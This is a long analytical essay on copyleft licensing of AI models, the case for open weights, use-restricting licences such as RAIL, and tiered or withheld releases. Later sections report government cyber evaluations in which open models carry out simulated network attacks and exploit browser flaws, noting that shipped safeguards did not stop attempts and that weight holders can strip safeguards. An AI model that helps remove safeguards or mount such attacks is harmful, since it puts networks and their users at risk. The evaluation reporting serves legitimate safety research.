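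The June 2025 text also covered distilled models if their makers aimed to reproduce the original's behaviour, and this was its most contested provision. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who reviews licences for the Open Source Initiative, was "skeptical that copyleft is a workable concept for models", especially when people use a model's output to train new ones. Duan (2025), in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, replied that he would look for a way to separate ordinary output from output that carries the model's knowledge, and might drop the provision if he couldn't find one.

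One participant in the forum thread *Distillation and OSS Licensing* compared such a clause to a graphics program whose makers claim rights over every picture drawn with it. Another answered that the clause would bind only people who had downloaded the model and accepted its terms, and only if they then distributed a new model distilled from it. I find this answer fair but limited. The same participant conceded that the clause would not bind anyone who collects the output through hosted access without seeing the licence, and that proving which model a smaller one came from would be expensive.

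The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* stays closer to the AGPL. It counts further training and merging with another model as modification. Anyone who passes on a copy must also pass on the source, and anyone who lets people use a modified version over a network must offer them the source. "Source" includes the weights but not the training datasets. A company that hosts only a derived model can comply by offering only that model for download. A company that hosts the model unchanged doesn't have to offer anything, a gap also found in the AGPL. The licence doesn't cover a model's output, so distilled models probably fall outside it.

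inno3 chose to write no new licence at all. Its proposal is a note that the owners of a copyleft program can attach to the licence they already use, explaining that a model built into the program counts as part of it. Anyone who owes the program's source code then also owes what a skilled person needs to change the model:

- the architecture
- the weights
- the code for training and evaluation
- the training settings
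- a description of the training data, a list of where to get it, or the data itself where the law allows
- instructions for retraining the model and putting it back into the program

The note does not cover a model that is only distributed on the same disc as the program, or one that the program calls through a public interface. Developers who build in someone else's pretrained model must still supply the weights and source code as distributed, but they don't have to track down training information they never had. They only have to identify the model and document their own work on it. This exception is large because so many developers start from a pretrained model.

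inno3 admits that a judge could reject the owners' reading. It points to a note in which the owners of the Linux kernel declared that ordinary programs running on it are not derived from it. Companies have relied on that note for thirty years without a court ever ruling on it. But the kernel's owners were giving up a possible claim, and courts readily hold people to a concession. inno3's note asks more of other people than they may have thought they owed, and it carries only as much weight as the licence underneath it.

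| Design | What triggers the duty | What the developer must share | Does that include training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAI | Training a generative model on code under the licence | Architecture and training data, presumably weights | Yes |
| ModelGo share-alike | Giving anyone a copy of the model or a derived version, or hosted access to either | The model and the related code | No |
| Fair AI Public License | Giving anyone a copy, or hosting a modified version | The weights and source code, or only the derived model if that is all it hosts | No |
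| inno3's note | Whatever triggers the licence of the program that contains the model | The model and what is needed to change it | A description or list of sources is enough where the data cannot lawfully be shared |

### A firm that offers only hosted access

Suppose a firm collects copyleft programs, pretrains a model on them, fine-tunes it on records of its own engineers' work, and sells hosted access to the model without ever giving anyone a copy.

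If the programs carry the CCAI licence, and training is not fair use, the firm must publish the architecture and the training data. The training data probably includes the engineers' records, since the model the firm sells was trained on them. The firm might well decide that using the corpus was not worth this disclosure.

The ModelGo and Fair AI licences would not require the firm to release anything, because they apply to models and the firm made its own. If it had instead fine-tuned a model that someone else had released under ModelGo share-alike, it would have to give its customers the fine-tuned model in source form, on the same terms. If that model had been under the Fair AI licence, the firm would have to offer them a download of the fine-tuned weights. Neither licence would require it to release the engineers' records. If the firm had hosted the other developer's model without fine-tuning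 it, ModelGo would still require it to supply the model, but the Fair AI licence would not require it to release anything.

inno3's note would have no effect on the corpus either. It could apply if the firm built its service on a copyleft program with the model inside. With a GPL program the firm would still owe nothing. With an AGPL program that it had modified, its customers could ask for everything on inno3's list. The firm might try to avoid this by moving the model to another server and having the program call it. The note tells readers to look at the model's role and ignore the packaging, but it also exempts models behind a public interface, so the outcome would depend on how the firm arranged the service.

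Of the four proposals, only CCAI addresses the programmers' original complaint. The other three mainly protect people who have already decided to publish a model or a program. However, CCAI is also the only proposal without a license text, and it depends on a question of copyright law that courts have not settled.

### Leaving the data out

A company that wants to keep its model closed can leave CCAI code out of the training data. It would lose very little at first, because programs already released stay available on their old terms, as MongoDB's AGPL versions did, and a project with many contributors would need their agreement to relicense its existing code. Even losing all strong copyleft code might be tolerable, because it accounted for about 9 per cent of the comments in Katzy's count.

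Companies could avoid the GPL too, but many still chose Linux because it was good, free and expensive to replace. Copyleft has leverage when people cannot easily do without the shared work. Training data gives it less leverage than a kernel does, because a corpus consists of millions of small works rather than one large one, and a developer can replace almost any of them with something similar. CCAI would therefore have the most force where good material is scarce, such as in a specialised programming language for which one community has written most of the code.

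Developers may also be able to create substitutes for copyleft code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) warns that AI coding assistants can rewrite a GPL library on demand, giving a company the same functionality without the obligations of the licence. The company could also train a model on the rewritten version.

Some programmers would consider exclusion a success, because they never wanted closed models to learn from their code. But they would have to trust the company to exclude it. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* notes that neither OpenAI nor GitHub had clarified what was in the training data for Codex, an early code-writing model. *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* identifies tracing such use as one of the main difficulties for share-alike terms. CCAI's requirement to publish the training data would make breaches easy to spot only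 among developers who complied with it.

The burden may fall mostly on people who read licences and follow them. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) gives Creative Commons' advice that authors use the most permissive licence that meets their goals, since stricter ones may get in the way of human users and do little to prevent use by AI. The advice is for people choosing Creative Commons licences, who often want to stop AI companies from using their work, whereas CCAI would allow that use on certain conditions. Still, a university group would probably worry more about those conditions than would a company that keeps its training data secret.

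### Licences that do not combine

A copyleft licence covers the whole of a derived work, so two copyleft licences conflict in a single work unless one allows combination with the other. Version 3 of the GPL and the AGPL allow combination with each other. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists an unresolved conflict in which a developer takes a GPL model and releases the next version under a copyleft licence from another family. When Duan and colleagues' program cannot reconcile two copyleft terms, it picks one and reports an error.

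Such licence clashes are likely in AI models because developers build them from many parts. Duan and colleagues give the example of MixLoRA. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, which has its own licence, on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, then released the result under Apache 2.0. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) warns that if one component of such a model were copyleft, the developer might have to share more than the other licences allow. A developer who cannot satisfy two licences at once has to drop one of the components, and the commons divides into sets of material that nobody can legally combine.

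The Fair AI Public License has already split into two versions. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, came with a list of forbidden uses that anyone sharing the model or its derivatives had to pass on. The Freedom of Development Project therefore published a second version, the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, with a matching list. The project states in the licence's notice that this version is not a free software licence, and recommends it only for derivatives of Stable Diffusion.

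Careful drafting can reduce the problem. The plain Fair AI licence lets users choose version 3 of the AGPL instead, and inno3's note proposes no new licence. In *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, Chandrasekhar defends the proliferation of licences because it helps communities work out what they want in return for their data. But her own example of Dolma, a training dataset from Ai2, is evidence against this. Ai2 released it under a custom licence that required users to report on the impact of what they made, then switched to a more permissive one after the community objected. This is only one case, but it suggests that people who build on shared data may accept less tailoring of licences than the data's owners would like.

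### One file and the whole model

As proposed, the CCAI licence could in principle oblige a company to open a model if just one of the hundred million files it was trained on carried the licence. inno3 objects that the licence might reach beyond the software it covers, and so could conflict with the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting other software. If one file's licence can impose terms on the model, so can the licence of any other file in the training data, and the owners may set different terms.

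The GPL also applies to a whole program when only part of it is GPL code, but the developer usually knows which part that is and can replace it. Nobody can cleanly remove one file's influence from a model's weights. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which costs far more than the file's contribution would justify.

The case for extending copyleft to a model is strong when everything the model can do comes from one copyleft program. The forum post *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* describes such a model, which has five million weights and was trained to memorise and reproduce the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL. The model's developer released the weights under the MIT licence to show that a draft of the Open Source AI Definition would have allowed it. It is hard to see why training should cancel the kernel programmers'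 terms.

Most models are very unlike that one, but some are closer to it than others. A model fine-tuned almost entirely on one community's code depends far more on that community's work than a general chatbot does. A final CCAI text could answer most of the objection by setting a threshold, such as a minimum share of the training data, but developers would then have a reason to keep each source just below it.

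### How much these licences are used

Hardly anyone uses the proposed copyleft licences for AI models. On the submission form for the share-alike licence, Duan answered "No" when asked whether any project had approved or used it. He first sent ModelGo licences to the Open Source Initiative in February 2025 and was still asking for a decision in July 2026, as Duan wrote in *[3rd Resubmission] ModelGo Zero License* (2026). That resubmission contains only the two licences without copyleft, and their definition of derived works no longer includes distilled models.

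Some developers of image models use the Fair AI Public License. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at least one component for such models carries the plain version of the licence, and other developers have used the Stable Diffusion version. A few developers have applied ordinary copyleft licences to their models. Duan and colleagues mention PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, and a set of Chinese models under the GPL.

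Developers who want to restrict their models forbid commercial use more often than they use copyleft. In May 2025, Duan and colleagues counted 9,730 models under one non-commercial Creative Commons licence on Hugging Face, which listed more than 1.4 million models. That licence bars companies from selling the model but does not require anyone to share improvements.

inno3's note was still a draft in June 2026, after a round of comments from the Free Software Foundation and the legal network of its European sister organisation. inno3 plans to try it first on Hermine, a program for checking licence compliance that it helps to maintain. Hermine did not yet contain a model.

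## The case that openly released weights are enough

Copyleft for models is rare, but many developers let anyone download their weights. On one view, this already gives users most of the control they need. Someone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer, fine-tune it and pass it on. A permissive licence is enough for all of this, and none of it requires the training data.

More than two hundred companies made much of this case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July 2026. Eight days earlier, the Chinese developer Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an answer to anyone in the US government who wanted to ban or limit open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated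 a ban and decided against it. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the chip maker Nvidia among the signatories. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is on the expanded list that Microsoft posted. Anthropic did not sign, and replied separately.

The signatories call weights "an important part" of the foundation for American AI and never claim that they are sufficient, but they ask nothing more of developers. They don't discuss licences, and they mention training data only when they ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets.

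### The letter's arguments

Much of the letter concerns dependence. When a business builds on hosted access to one company's model, that company controls the price, the terms and whether the model continues to exist. With open weights, the signatories argue, the business can keep its data private, adapt the model to its needs and run it anywhere. A university or a startup can start with an advanced model without paying to train one, and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs it. As an example of local control, Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

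The signatories also expect that if many firms are allowed to host and adapt the same model, they will have to compete on price and service, as will the makers of chips and applications.

Advocates of open weights argue that they improve safety because outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. This is right about testing, since a researcher with the weights can run any test she likes and look at the calculations inside the model. But a model is harder to repair than ordinary software, because nobody can find a fault in the weights and simply delete it.

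The letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. The comparison supports the claim that many people can build on freely available work. It gives weaker support to the claim that weights alone are enough, because those pioneers insisted on source code, and Stallman also insisted on copyleft.

### A copy that nobody can recall

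The signatories admit that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control". This gives users their power, but the signatories list it as a risk, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk of misuse from releasing dangerous models irreversible for the same reason.

On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, raised its price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one. Mozilla calls this the first rise in list price for an open model. When a closed developer raises its price, customers must pay it or switch to a different model and check that their work still comes out right. DeepSeek's customers can also get the same model from another company. In late November Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, listed 19 companies hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 hosting GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

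Open weights also make a model harder to withdraw. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until 1 July. A government could forbid people to use an open model too, but neither it nor the developer could switch off existing copies. A hospital that has spent months checking one version of an open model can keep using that version even if the developer replaces it.

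Leaving a closed model can also be easy. Customers of Vercel's gateway, a service that passes their requests on to many models, can switch models by editing one line. Open weights add the ability to keep using the same model after leaving its supplier.

This works less well when nobody else hosts the model. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, but in November Artificial Analysis listed only Mistral as a host. Users who wanted to leave would have needed to run a model with more than a trillion weights on their own hardware. Changing hosts may also change the results. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how accurately different hosts run the same open model.

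### What a copy leaves out

A copy of the weights gives users two of the five parts of collective control. They can run the model, if they can get the hardware, and they can change it by fine-tuning. They may share their improvements, but without copyleft a company can keep its own improvements closed. The signatories count this as an advantage, since open weights let organisations that create value "own that value".

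Having a copy of the weights also doesn't give anyone a say in what the developer builds next. And it makes harmful use harder to restrain, because people who run their own copy can ignore safety rules as well as price rises.

### How far open models lag

A user's ability to leave a closed model depends on how good the open models are. Several groups have estimated how many months open models trail closed ones.

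Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for general capability and scores cyber skills separately. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combined score, and counts the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their data private. AISI tested models on cyber tasks and simulated networks, and The Decoder reports the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

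| Estimate | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, fit on METR data, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's cyber tests, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
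| Epoch AI, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks is the most revealing result in the table. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data, so the private scores are probably a better guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar work.

Mozilla's estimate is based on little data. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. That model, a version of Kimi K2, managed tasks of about an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025.

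yaroslavvb's method has a different weakness, which he points out himself. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and so matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. A short lag in months can go with a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving fast.

The gap in points also depends on the test. In July Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In September the firm changed some of the tests, and the gap between the same two models doubled. Kimi K3 scored 44 and Claude Fable 5 scored 50 on the new version, which is preserved in an archive by The Code. Newer closed models had reached 53. By November, on another new version, the best open model scored 46. Claude Fable 5.2 led the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. SnipVote's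 *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Hugging Face post, gives 65 for closed models, apparently on the same index. Scores from different versions are not comparable, but the harder tests seem to show differences that the older ones did not. Four months therefore looks like a low estimate of the lag on difficult work, and six to ten months looks more realistic.

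For many users, the lag matters less than whether an open model can do the job. The same commenter on LessWrong had access to one of the best closed models but still sometimes used a small open one for programming, because having to supervise it closely kept the code understandable.

A copy does age, however. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If that continued, a user who kept one model for a year would see new open models handle tasks 2^(12/3.9), or about eight, times as long. She could refuse an update, but staying with the old model would cost her more each month. Most customers do not stay: 81 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July went through models that had not been there six months before. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies measure and sell the use of language models.)

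### Prices and usage

Open models cost about a quarter as much as closed ones, with average prices of $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens, according to SnipVote's summary. The difference is smaller for the strongest open models, which use many tokens on each task. In July, Artificial Analysis paid $0.94 per task for Kimi K3, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

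People have responded to the prices. On OpenRouter, a gateway like Vercel's, open models' share of tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 per cent in a year, according to SnipVote. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, compared with about 7 trillion in the same week of 2025. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open models processed 56 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August.

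These figures cover only part of the market, so they are not market shares. According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's count excludes the developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own machines. It therefore misses most users of closed chatbots and the people who have taken the most control of open models. Vercel's share for open models counts just four developers, all of which serve their own models. A customer who buys hosted access from DeepSeek benefits from a low price but does not get a copy of the weights.

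Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). This suggests that people mostly run small models themselves and use large ones through hosts.

There is better evidence that customers adapt open models. Fireworks, a hosting company, announced in November that it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models. OpenRouter's total traffic averages 30 trillion a day. The Fireworks figure is the company's own. Lambert (2026) reports it in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls all the measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

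Vercel's figures also allow a partial test of the claim about competition. The average price per token on its gateway fell by 13.6 per cent in July, but Vercel calculates that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Customers saved money by switching to cheaper models, while the more expensive ones generally did not drop in price. Open models accounted for 36 per cent of tokens and 8.6 per cent of spending that month, while Anthropic accounted for 30 per cent of tokens and 65 per cent of spending. Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's. Open weights gave customers a cheap alternative for ordinary work, but most still paid a few closed developers for the hardest work.

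### The signatories' interests

Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and smaller signatories such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI mainly host open models. All of them gain when good models are free, whoever trained them. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Nvidia Buys the ‘Home Shelf’ of Open AI* that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the main place to download open weights, for about $13 billion.

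Other signatories keep their best models closed. Epoch AI lists the strongest models it tested from OpenAI, Google and Meta as available only through hosted access. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025, and it scores about 141 on Epoch AI's scale. Two days later the company launched GPT-5, which scores 150, without releasing its weights. Fortune asked whether such companies' support for open models was genuine.

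Supporters' commercial motives do not refute the argument that openly released weights are enough. A downloaded model keeps working whether or not Nvidia makes money from it, and anyone can check how many companies host Kimi K3.1 Pro. These motives may even make the support more reliable, since firms that sell chips and hosting have a lasting reason to want good free models.

The signatories' interests matter more when users have to rely on their future actions. None of them promises in the letter to release anything. They ask the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and no premature restrictions, and each company remains free to withhold the weights of its next model.

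## Whether a community should forbid dangerous uses or withhold dangerous models

Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can use it to write malware, and a free-software licence does not forbid it. The free-software movement accepted this for programs and left harmful uses to the law. Some AI developers want more restraint for models. They can forbid certain uses in the licence or keep the weights of their most capable models private. Legislators can also set conditions on release.

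### Licences that forbid listed uses

The best-known licences that restrict use are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. In 2022 BigScience, a large research collaboration, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, under one of them. The licence lets people copy and modify the model, but one clause forbids them to use it "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

The restrictions also apply to modified versions of a model. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes the terms for StarCoder, a code-writing model that the BigCode project released in May 2023. Anyone who shares StarCoder or a modified version must include the same restrictions, or similar ones, in their agreement with the recipient. They must also supply a model card (a document describing the model) at least as good as the original. If a company fine-tunes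 StarCoder and sells the result to a bank, the bank must accept the list of forbidden uses, and so must anyone to whom the bank passes the model. Copyleft terms also pass to each new recipient, but they include a duty to share improvements, whereas the BigCode licence lets the company keep its improved weights closed.

Responsible AI Licenses, the initiative behind these licences, argues that developers normally give up control over how their work is used when they release it, and that this can keep research from spreading. By this argument, a list of forbidden uses allows more releases, because a worried developer might otherwise publish nothing.

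*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12 per cent of the licensed models carried use restrictions, and 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. The paper describes adoption of use restrictions as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024) counted about 41,700 models with such restrictions in January 2024, and the later figure is nearly 79,000, but the share fell from over 20 per cent to about 12. Some developers have also changed their minds. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but not on R1, and the developers of Stable Diffusion dropped their restrictions and later brought them back.

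Developers know little about whether anyone keeps to the lists of forbidden uses. A program that scans products for GPL code could also find code under a RAIL licence, but it could not detect how people use it. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking such use "severely lacking". In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell noted omissions in the BigScience licence and wondered how far its drafters meant to pursue unethical users and how far they meant to express concern.

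### The Free Software Foundation's objection

The Free Software Foundation rejected these licences in April 2026, in a post called "RAIL: Nonfree and unethical". *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces the post's summary, which treats any software licence that denies users their freedom as nonfree and unethical by definition. This will not persuade anyone who doubts the definition, but the Foundation also gave practical reasons, which Slashdot quotes. A developer can forbid a list of harms and still withhold the training data and source code, so the licence makes the model look ethical while giving users no more control than before. The licence may also keep the model from people who would use it for the common good. The Foundation would prefer that governments and communities support free tools, and that copyright owners transfer their rights to organisations that can afford to enforce copyleft.

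Stallman made a fuller version of the argument earlier, about programs, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He points out that a clause against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A clause against torture fails because states practise torture, and a developer has to ask a state's courts to enforce the licence. American courts have dismissed suits by torture victims on the ground that their treatment was a national security secret, and Stallman expects they would dismiss a programmer's suit too.

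People disagree about many other activities. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using a program to cause pain to any animal with a spine, and Stallman, who supports medical experiments on animals, would not want it to succeed. An operating system has hundreds of components. If each came with its own prohibition, users would have to check every prohibition before starting a task, and Stallman thinks most would switch to proprietary systems.

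AI models have only part of this patchwork so far. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that generates RAIL licences from 25 standard clauses, ten of them compulsory. People made 308 licences with it in fourteen months, and about half of them customised the optional clauses. Developers evidently agree on the main prohibitions, such as malware and deception, which answers Stallman's worry about idiosyncratic restrictions, such as a licence that allows every vegetable except spinach. They agree less on the wording. BigScience forbids harassing others, while Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid generating content that "promotes or encourages hatred". A novelist who used a model to write a bigot's speech might therefore break Google's clause but not BigScience's.

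McDuff and colleagues also make a more modest case for the licences than the Foundation makes against them. They want developers to have the option of restricting use, and they admit that restrictions could slow research or confuse people. They cite the French government's centre for digital regulation, which prefers highly open models whose licences forbid unethical use.

Some commenters on Slashdot replied that the Foundation restricts people too, since the GPL forbids closing a program and version 3 forbids devices that block modified versions. But copyleft limits what someone may do to the next recipient of the program, while a RAIL licence limits what they may do with their own copy. A defender of RAIL could answer that the victim of a harassment campaign deserves protection as much as the next recipient does. The disagreement is then about who should provide that protection. Stallman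 thinks a developer should have no more power over users than a maker of pens has over what people write.

Stallman does allow developers one kind of influence, choosing which features to build. That choice is harder with a model than with a text editor, because the skill that lets a model find software flaws for repair also lets it find flaws to attack. McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers will deliberately weaken their models in certain subjects because they cannot trace violations.

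How well the licences work as a means of collective control depends heavily on who writes the list of forbidden uses. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who helped create the BigCode licence, calls them "social vehicles toward decentralized control of AI" in the subtitle of his column *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023). BigCode partly fit that description. By May 2023 it had 675 participants from 62 countries, and anyone in the project could join the working groups, including the one on law and ethics. But the final decisions belonged to a steering committee led by one person from Hugging Face and one from the software company ServiceNow. Most developers write or choose the list themselves.

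A list of forbidden uses probably has the most effect on businesses with something to lose, since criminals and armies have much less reason to comply. A firm's lawyers, for example, may well stop it from selling a surveillance product built on a model whose licence forbids surveillance.

### Amodei's case for testing before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point when he opposed a ban that American officials were reportedly considering on the use of Chinese open models by US companies. He wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, in reply to the open letter in favour of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes him as opposing such bans while supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems.

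Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear, that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, has little to do with openness, since a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious faults. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, because a developer can hardly monitor how people use them and cannot withdraw them. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards.

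Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from startups and universities. A strong model could still be released openly under this rule, but one that proved dangerous in testing would have to stay closed, because its developer could not correct the mistake after an open release. He does not specify which test results should block a release, and much of the dispute would be about that.

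The open letter's signatories argue that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, and biology worries him most. A capable model might let an attacker act quickly, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He thinks the question should be settled by testing, but the tests would have to be global to work, which requires the Chinese government to take part. He thinks it might, because a biological attack would threaten China too.

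Critics have pointed to the interests of Amodei's company. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open models would protect American AI companies but says this was never his goal, which is consistent with his opposition to the ban. The same test could still burden open developers more than closed ones. If a model showed a dangerous skill, a closed developer could block the relevant requests and offer hosted access, while an open developer would have to remove the skill from the model or give up the release.

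### How much time withholding buys

If one developer withholds a dangerous model, another may release an equally capable one a few months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the delay at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar ones.

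AISI got the lower figure from 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually need ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. "The Last Ones", for example, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a well-run company.

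The estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives a partial answer.

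| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older, and completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The safeguards it came with did not stop it from attempting the attack. But three months after the April jump, it was still far behind the best closed models, so the lag seems longest on the hardest work in cybersecurity too.

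In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted the warning to mean that nobody can keep powerful offensive tools in well-meaning hands anymore, and agreed. If so, withholding one model cannot prevent misuse, but it can still be worth doing if defenders can use the delay.

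In cybersecurity, defenders can often use a delay before open release to prepare, since a few months with a strong closed model are enough to find and repair many flaws. Biology is different if Amodei is right that defences take years. A six-month delay would then be of little use, and withholding a model would help only if every developer able to build one like it also withheld theirs.

### Release in tiers

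Some researchers want to replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that a developer should open a model only as far as it can show is safe. They would leave most models open, including those already released that pose little risk, and use narrower forms of access for frontier models that exceed a risk threshold but have clear scientific value.

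| Form of access | Who gets it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Run, change and pass on the model |
| Verified access | Researchers with approved credentials | Download the model and work on it under security rules |
| Sandbox | Selected researchers and developers | Experiment without receiving the weights |

Verified access is modeled on medical research, where archives such as UK Biobank give sensitive data only to approved researchers who keep it secure. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

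Özcan and colleagues argue for common standards because developers judge similar models so differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek meanwhile released the weights of an updated R1, which beat Opus 4 on combined scores for general ability. Those scores do not measure help with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, only that one developer's caution does not restrain another. They propose that government AI safety institutes work with experts on chemical and biological weapons to set the thresholds and publish the tests.

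Verified access solves less than the comparison with medical archives suggests. If one approved researcher leaks the weights, the restricted release becomes an open one. The approval process would also exclude many people who contribute to free software. The volunteers who started OpenWrt, for example, needed no credentials. A tiered system would suit university laboratories much better than hobbyists, unless the institutes found a way to judge people without relying on where they work.

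### What withholding costs

A developer that keeps a model closed can detect misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. It can also do these things for bad reasons, or because a government orders it to. Noqta (2026) describes a June essay by the security researcher Niels Provos, who used the sudden loss of Claude Fable 5 that month as his example. Provos added that users of open weights can record all of a model's reasoning for an audit.

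Closing a model makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. Özcan and colleagues, who favour restricting the most dangerous models, concede that people can still get even heavily protected closed models to do what their developers forbid. The main advantage of closing a model is that its developer can respond after misuse occurs.

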